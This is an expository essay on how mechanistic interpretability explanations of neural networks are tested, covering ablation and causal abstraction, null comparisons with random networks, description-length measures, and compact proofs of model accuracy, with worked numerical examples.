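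Critics of their paper reply that even this comparison is generous. They say the theory has mostly explained things that experimenters already knew, and has had little practical use apart from scaling learning rates, which engineers could also have worked out by trial and error or with a toy model. They add that it doesn't try to recover the algorithm inside a given network, so nobody could use it to audit one. The complaint that it mostly explains known results is a little harsh, since the exponents for TinyStories and WikiText came from a formula with no free parameters. The complaint about algorithms seems right, and it means that the "theory of deep learning" in the paper's title would leave out most of what interpretability researchers want to know.

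Another reply is that mathematics has explained so little about large models probably because we lack a theory of data. Data must be a large part of the answer, but not all of it, since whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm depended on its attention. A theory that predicts mechanisms would need to combine the structure of the data with the way a particular architecture learns.

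Theorists have done this in a few small cases. Muşat and colleagues derived the stages in which an induction head forms, and others have shown mathematically why networks that learn modular arithmetic represent numbers as waves. In these cases, interpretability researchers had already found the mechanism by taking a network apart, and theorists then explained why training leads to it.

The theory of batch sizes could help predict when induction heads appear. For optimizers such as Adam, theorists have argued that doubling the batch size and multiplying the learning rate by √2 should leave training nearly unchanged when progress is measured in examples instead of updates. Induction heads should then appear after half as many updates. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted has no term for the learning rate, and it gives only 23 percent fewer updates when the batch size doubles. Varying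 the batch size and learning rate together would show whether a law of training can account for part of the formula's unexplained exponent.

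## Which causal tests must an explanation pass?

A theory of why training produces a mechanism, such as Muşat and colleagues' theory of induction heads, needs a correct description of that mechanism. Otherwise, the theory would explain something that doesn't exist, so researchers need to carefully test the mechanisms they propose.

### Why correlation is not enough

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has similar problems. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights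 and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in the activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict this from the activations, also did better than chance.

Random weights scramble a sentence's words but don't erase them, so "brilliant" and "tedious" still lead to different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. The probe's success shows only that the information is present. Trained networks also carry information they never use, some of it inherited from the vectors for individual words. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to alter that information and see whether the output changes.

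### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three tests of this kind in 2022 for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom handed the ticket to", where the right answer is "Anna".

F is a score for the behaviour, in this case how much more likely the model is to output the right name than the wrong one. M is the whole model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the score after the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without the parts in the set K.

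- The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
- It is complete if F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K) for every set K of its parts.
- It is minimal if, for each part v, there is some set K of other parts whose removal makes v matter, so that F(C \ K) changes clearly when v goes too.

Suppose two heads, A and B, do the same job. The model scores 10 with either one and 0 with neither. A circuit that contains only A is faithful, since it scores 10. But it isn't complete, because removing A takes the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the model's score at 10. A circuit with both heads passes all three tests. Removing A from it has no effect while B is present, but once B is gone, removing A takes the score from 10 to 0.

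Shilov and colleagues found a real example of this in the six neurons behind the choice of words after "an". A circuit with only the strongest of these neurons would look fairly faithful but would miss the backups. Checking completeness takes a lot of computation. A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so researchers test only some of them.

All these scores also depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the removed part. Suppose a head outputs 10 for half of all sentences and 12 for the other half, and the score is that output minus 8. On a sentence where the head outputs 12, the score is 4.

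| Replacement for the 12 | New score | Apparent effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −8 | 12 |
| The head's average, 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Its value on a sentence of the other kind, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Its value on another sentence of the same kind, 12 | 4 | 0 |

Replacing the head's output with zero makes the head look very important, mainly because this removes a constant 10 that carries no information about the sentence. Replacing it with the average, 11, keeps the constant, but the head never writes 11, so later layers might react to it oddly. A value from another sentence is realistic, but the result then depends on which sentence the experimenter picks. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which replacement was used.

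Faithfulness in this sense concerns only the output. Many writers use the word more broadly to mean that an explanation matches what the network does internally, which requires a different kind of test.

### Causal abstraction, with a network that adds three numbers

Ablation can show that a part matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction tests claims about computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines it for two causal models. L is the network, whose variables are its activations, and H is a simpler algorithm with a few variables. An intervention overrides how some variables normally work, for example by fixing them at chosen values, and lets the rest of the computation run.

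The definition needs two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. In practice, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables. Since trained networks seldom keep one quantity in one neuron, researchers usually allow a change of coordinates first, called an alignment map.

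The usual intervention is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. Take a small network that adds three numbers a, b and c with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 2(a + b) − c

h₂ = 2c − (a + b)

output = h₁ + h₂

The hypothesis is that the network first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Neither neuron holds s on its own, but a linear change of coordinates recovers s = (2h₁ + h₂)/3 and c = (h₁ + 2h₂)/3. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace s with 9, its value on (4, 5, 1), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is correct.

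| Run | s | c | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 1) | 9 | 1 | 17 | −7 | 10 |
| (1, 2, 3) with s from (4, 5, 1) | 9 | 3 | 15 | −3 | 12 |

The network outputs 12, as predicted. Moving a whole neuron from one run to the other would have given 20 or −4. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs, and the share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

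A rival algorithm could compute b + c first and then add a. It gives the same sums on every ordinary input, but we can distinguish the two algorithms by swapping activations between inputs. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the hidden activations 3 and 3. If we replace b + c with its value from (4, 5, 1), which is 6, the rival predicts 7 for the first input and 8 for the second. But because their hidden activations are identical, the same swap in this layer must give both inputs the same output, so no change of coordinates can make the rival's predictions correct.

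In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds them by gradient descent, adjusting the map until swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Earlier work failed to find this algorithm in groups of neurons, but found it after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

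### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

Because a computer searches for the map, a good deal depends on how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on its complexity, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
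- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has layers enough, for the algorithm to fit.
- The network solves the task.

The rival algorithm could not fit the adding network because the network fails the second condition. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost certainly meet this condition when training begins.

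Roughly speaking, the proof turns the map into a lookup table. If every input produces distinct activations, a map can carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the input from its activations, computing the algorithm's answer after the swap, and selecting activations that produce that answer.

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in a small network's third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear maps were almost perfect in all three. The nonlinear maps reached over 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

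The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the person who receives something. Their algorithm first records the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. In the largest model, a complex map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

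However, the accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names. On the task with two pairs, no map got beyond about 50 percent for an algorithm that carries the first object forward, so a map that exists in theory may still be hard to find.

### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps can still give misleading results. Its example is a hypothetical model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". One direction in the model's activations controls the verb. Another happens to separate male from female subjects, but no later computation uses it to choose the verb.

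Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Let g be −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Let n control the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both. Now suppose that the map treats g + n as a single variable and leaves g − n alone:

| Run | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
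| The woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| The man, with g + n from the woman | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

The swap changes the verb because the map has connected two directions that are separate in the model, which makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

Running the unaltered model exposes this false account, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. A false account that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs is harder to catch. The team report that distributed alignment search, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found parasite features in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High accuracy on swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient, even with linear maps. Feucht and colleagues' account of addition is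 better supported than one based on swaps alone, because they also ablated the neurons and described what individual neurons write.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had earlier made a similar argument, that ordinary objects implement almost any program if one may match physical states to program states freely enough. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. They hold that a network does implement every algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because an experimenter can use the map to alter the network and get any result the algorithm predicts.

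They deny that every such algorithm explains the network. People usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it will handle new inputs, or how further training will change it. The boundaries of a task are often vague as well. A working map would probably be enough if people wanted to account for only one fixed list of inputs and outputs.

If an algorithm explains how a network performs a task, new inputs should set the same internal variables correctly. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child compares the members of each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down. An algorithm explains the child's success if the same procedure works for new objects, which a lookup table can't handle because it has no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence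 that locating variables with linear maps helps predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

The failure on unfamiliar names supports this reply, because the test on new inputs exposed the kind of map that the theorem shows is possible. But many researchers had hoped that causal abstraction alone would identify the algorithm a network uses, and if the reply is right, they must also judge which new inputs count. Even success on new sentences would not rule out a parasite feature, because a direction that separates male from female subjects will probably do so in those sentences too.

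### How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for an exhaustive search.

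They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had about 536 such interpretations each on average, for a total of 45,543. In a second search, they started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them perfectly under interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

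The numbers grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 readings by the first method and 8 by the second. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one reading by the first method, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one fit by the second. The problem also appeared outside logic gates, in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

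These counts somewhat overstate the problem. One algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations, and the circuit search required faithfulness but not completeness. Two interchangeable heads, A and B, would count as three circuits (A, B, and both together), and a completeness test would reject A alone and B alone. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so the data can rule out few readings. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates. But a completeness test would not distinguish between rival readings of the same circuit, or between two algorithms that both pass every swap.

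Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux, Portet and colleagues note that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but predict the same results. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network can accept several explanations if they predict the same results for anything that person might do to it. A theory of why training produces a particular algorithm requires identifying that algorithm. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

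Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by asking whether two networks work the same way, without specifying how they work. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then compare activations. If the second network resembles the first about as closely as the first network's variants do, the two probably share an explanation.

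The method was tried on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, some by sorting and others by counting. Networks that used different versions of sorting had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with those that counted. On the task of naming the recipient, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score across the two families was 0.13, in line with earlier findings that they use different circuits. A researcher could therefore study a small model and have some reason to apply the result to a larger one. But the method requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and since one tiny network had 85 perfect circuits, there may be no single answer to that.

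### Comparison with random networks

These experiments used untrained models as a null test, which checks whether a method gives the same result on a network that has learned nothing.

Sparse autoencoders do badly on some of these tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on the activations and scored automated descriptions of each feature by how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated it. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and were further apart in the smallest models.

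The random transformers probably scored well because they preserved information about which token they had received. In a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that "cat" no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell almost to chance. The random transformers' features tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. The researchers don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

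In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and put random parts in the autoencoder. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a causal test, which uses the features to make precise edits to the model, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The comparison is a little unfair, because one of the three versions lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

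Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result. All four reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 percent.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose making the comparison with random networks a formal statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomized copies, then calculates

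p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the result. In a test with 20 random copies of BERT, probes for whether a review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. However, a test with only 20 copies can easily miss real differences. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and it rises to 0.095 if a single copy does as well as the trained model. The result for reviews is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially since the later layers were starting to outperform the random copies.

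Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call this a very low bar and suggest borrowing more methods from other sciences. Psychologists responded to many false findings by registering their analyses in advance, using larger samples and correcting for the number of comparisons. An interpretability researcher could state beforehand which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. The result would come with a measure of uncertainty, as the results of clinical trials do. For the XOR network, the researcher would report thousands of explanations that fit equally well.

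These precautions matter most in surveys of whole models. If an AI agent tests 400,000 neurons for some property at the 5 percent level, about 20,000 will pass even if none has it. A comparison with random networks can show that training produced a pattern, but not that a researcher has described the pattern correctly.

### What a pass would establish

If an account of how a language model adds passed all these tests, researchers would know that, on sums like those they tried, certain activations carry the partial results and the answer depends on them as the account describes. They would also know that the same method does not find this in untrained networks. They could then predict how particular changes would affect the model, but most published explanations have not met this standard.

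Passing these tests would still not show that the account is the only one that fits, or that the model adds the same way when the numbers appear in a citation or a story. Another model trained on the same text might use a different method, as the clock and pizza networks do. The tests also don't measure how much of the model's behaviour an account covers, so an account of addition could pass them all and leave nearly all the model's other behaviour unexplained.

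## How do prediction, brevity and proof show that a theory is good?

An account of a mechanism can pass every causal test and still be a poor theory. It may be as long as the list of facts it explains, or hold only for the inputs researchers tested. Researchers have therefore proposed also judging a theory by how well it predicts, how short it is, and whether it helps prove something about the network.

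### Old data, new inputs and new networks

Some predictions are much harder than others. Fitting existing data is easiest, because researchers can always add more detail. A list of a neuron's activations on a thousand passages matches those activations perfectly but can't predict its activations on the next passage. Predicting how the same network will respond to new inputs is harder. Researchers test neuron descriptions this way when they have a judge model use them to predict activations in unfamiliar text. Predicting what a different network or a new training run will do is harder still. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads appear does this, as do the loss exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated from text.

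Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put part of this distinction into symbols. If E is the explanation, x_T the data that researchers fitted and x_I the data that came later, then

accuracy = P(x_T | E)

fruitfulness = P(x_I | E)

An explanation that correctly predicts later data is more convincing if researchers looked for cases that could disprove it than if the later data were similar to the data it was based on.

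Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable predictions about neural networks typically apply only within closely related settings. Examples include the predictions that more computing power tends to improve performance and that models retrained on new data forget old skills. The law of gravity, by contrast, covers both a falling stone and the Moon. Nguyen adds that most deep learning research starts from an experiment that works and explores from there, so few results confirm a prediction made beforehand. The exponents for TinyStories and WikiText did confirm one, though only for small transformers.

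### Why the choice of test text matters

In ordinary text, many properties occur together, so different explanations can make the same predictions. Suppose one researcher thinks a neuron detects questions and another thinks it detects question marks. Millions of normal sentences would support both explanations. Questions without question marks would distinguish between them, but a random sample may contain very few.

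This is the reasoning behind the argument that testingthewaters made in November 2026 about Goodfire's neuron studies, that a theory proves its worth in novel situations. The post suggests several kinds of text to try:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated hidden process
- random words strung together
- rare tokens and phrases that make models behave strangely
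- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in later training
- malicious prompts, including those designed to get around a model's safety training.

It also proposes, as a simple baseline, that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt. If a prompt openly asks for help with a crime, anyone can guess that the model will refuse, so an explanation that predicts the refusal adds little.

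Small changes in wording can change which features are most active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, which is k / (40 − k) when the lists share k features. In one example, a minor rewording of a sentence about growing a pathogen culture changed its features to ones about workplace culture.

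When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the average index was 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoders and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's, or about 11 and 18 surviving features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 and 14 features survived. They treat these figures as upper limits because a worse paraphrase may exist. Not all of this change is a fault in the explanations, since replacing a single word also changed the model's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. A thesaurus can also supply a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

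### Counting the bits

Adding detail improves the fit, so researchers need some way to charge for it. One way is to measure an explanation's description length, which counts the bits needed to state the explanation and the bits needed to state whatever it leaves open:

total length = |E| + log₂ (1 / P(data | E))

If the explanation makes the data certain, P is 1 and the second term is zero. If it leaves eight equally likely possibilities, the second term is 3 bits.

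A network that adds perfectly modulo 113 solves 12,769 problems, each with 113 possible answers. Writing out every answer in a fixed order takes 12,769 × log₂ 113 bits, or about 87,000. The rule (a+b)%113, in which % means "remainder after dividing by", takes nine characters of 8 bits each, or 72 bits.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for what it leaves open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 87,087 | 0 | 87,087 |
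| The rule, give or take one | about 100 | 20,238 | about 20,300 |
| The exact rule | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The vague rule is easy to state, but it leaves three possible answers to every problem, so specifying the network's answer takes another 1.58 bits per problem. If the network makes 128 mistakes, the exact rule needs a list of exceptions, each taking about 20.5 bits to identify the problem and the network's answer. The rule and its exceptions then take about 2,700 bits in total, still far fewer than the table. With only ten problems, however, the table would take 68 bits, fewer than the rule, so a rule is worth stating only if it covers enough cases.

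The measure also captures a quality that the physicist David Deutsch looks for in explanations, that they should be hard to vary. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter, but any other sad god would do equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is different, because changing any part of that explanation spoils its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit can increase

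log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where k is the explanation's complexity. If k is its length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this is the total length with a minus sign in front. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can shorten overall.

One of Sharkey's complaints about sparse autoencoders is that they gain by giving common combinations of features their own dictionary entries. Counting bits helps with this problem. Naming one entry out of a million takes about 20 bits, and naming two out of a thousand takes about 10 bits each, so the larger dictionary saves nothing and takes more bits to write down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that training for description length instead of sparsity avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

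The result depends on which data the explanation has to cover. The formula (a+b)%113 describes a network that uses the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm equally well, because both give the same answers. An explanation of how a network adds must also cover its activations. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, a wave formula accounted for over 85 percent of the variation in 433 neurons. If the activations and the errors both roughly follow bell curves, the formula saves at least 1.4 bits per activation, or more than 7 million bits over all the problems. Each neuron's formula needs only a few numbers, so stating the formulas takes far fewer bits than they save.

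Length also depends on what the reader already knows, since the rule is short only for someone who understands the symbol %. Short descriptions can also be useless to people. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

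In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a test of explanations that combines brevity with accuracy. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work. The test turns an explanation of the network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. A better explanation should allow a shorter calculation, a higher guaranteed minimum or both. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program must check any part of the explanation it uses.

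Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average, and all used much the same method. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

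The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million. A much shorter one, called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, analyzes attention, copying and the direct route around the head separately. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on lists that mix them. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head attends to. They use a worst-case bound for small numbers as a group instead of checking each one.

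| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column shows how many numbers someone who accepts the explanation would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour. The cubic proof works very well, since it needs about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. After that, the guarantee falls quickly. The networks' accuracy hasn't changed, so the difference between 99.9 and 70.2 percent comes from the simplifications in the proof. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely,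 as expected if the test measures the quality of the explanation.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The head's attention comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a very simple matrix plus a small remainder that looks like noise. In the real network these remainders mostly don't reinforce one another, so the product is also close to something simple. But we can't assume this in a proof without justification. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of remainders, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee was worthless.

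Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes several layers at once. The largest possible error after layer l is

ε(l) = K × ε(l−1) + new error

where K is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer. The actual error may stay tiny.

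This method gave no useful guarantee for the whole of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but it did give one within a single MLP layer. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. The researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty for this, so that one feature would dominate each neuron on each token. With the penalty, keeping only the dominant features in one layer preserved 63 percent of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10 percent without it.

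Ladner and Althoff proved a more limited result, a maximum for how far an autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the layer it imitates, for every input in a region around a given sentence. In GPT-2, the differences became large in later layers. Retraining an autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the guaranteed maximum by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to survive every change in that region.

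Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. If they are right, even well-understood networks would need long proofs, so the length of a proof would not depend only on how well people understand the network.

### How a network multiplies permutations

Compact proofs have helped with a dispute about one-hidden-layer networks that learn to multiply permutations. A permutation rearranges some objects, and multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 products to learn.

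Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. The network would compute

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

score(c) = tr( ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel to give the identity matrix. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the score is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case. In the main network they studied, scores calculated from just two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the real scores. Putting them in place of the real ones lowered the loss by 70 percent.

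Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way and found no evidence that they multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They concluded that neurons check simple facts about the answer, for example whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first moves this object to some place i. The second permutation takes whatever is in some place j and moves it to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers:

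| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permutation moves the object to place i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second permutation takes from place j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when i = j, that is, when the object ends up in place 1. Twenty-five facts of this kind identify any permutation. The permutations that share such a fact form a coset.

ReLU turns negative sums into zero too, so one neuron outputs zero for both a match and half of the mismatches, and the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to distinguish them. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only for a match. The networks still scored 100 percent and their average loss fell from 0.000002 to less than a trillionth, although they had never been trained with the absolute value. Swapping the weights for the first and second permutations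 lowered accuracy to 1 percent. The coset account predicts both results.

So each account had causal evidence behind it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both. One representation of the permutations uses 4 × 4 matrices, which shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The network has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, b and b′:

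neuron(x, y) = ReLU( b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′ )

The vector a is the same for all 25. The first term is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. But since ρ(x) only shuffles the five vectors, this term can take only five values, as Stander and colleagues had observed. This account specifies how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account did.

It also makes a short proof possible. An ideal network of this form has a symmetry that makes all 14,400 products equally easy, so checking one is enough. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by more than that in the ideal network, the real network must also be right.

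Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks. For most of the others, the guarantee was zero. The coset account gave a guarantee of zero for all 100. The researchers examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their description, for instance because they lacked neurons for some of the pairs. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

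The failed proofs are perhaps the most useful result, because they revealed gaps in the account that the researchers had not noticed before. All 100 networks were almost perfectly accurate and showed both of the earlier patterns, though some of the exceptions had a higher loss and larger weights. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results again fit the coset account. Those interventions could have refuted the account but did little to confirm it. A proof with a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against one, because it may only mean that nobody found a good way to turn a partly correct explanation into a proof.

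The third account also explained why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one of the two representations that use 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The more common one needs a set of five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, networks more often learn those with smaller sets. This pattern holds across many networks, but Wu and colleagues explained it only after it had been found. Which representations a particular network learns still depends on its random starting weights.

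### Estimates in place of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with noise by studying what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It now looks for estimates that are based on a network's structure but not guaranteed to be accurate.

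A single neuron shows the difference between such an estimate and sampling. Suppose it has weights 0.6 and 0.8, and its two inputs vary independently along standard bell curves. Their weighted sum also follows a standard bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so one can calculate that the average activation after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the neuron's activations on 100 random inputs would instead give that value with a typical error of 0.06. In a larger network, one can calculate averages, variances and similar statistics layer by layer, assuming that quantities are unrelated unless they have a known connection. Because that assumption can be wrong, the result is an estimate and not a proof.

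The talk *Low probability estimation* introduces the centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, an estimate based on a network's structure can always be at least as good as one based on running the network on random inputs. This would matter most for rare events. If a network fails on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 random inputs has a 99 percent chance of missing the failure, but an estimate from the structure could in principle detect it. The principle also suggests a definition of understanding, since someone who fully understood a network should never be worse at estimating its behaviour than someone who only samples it.

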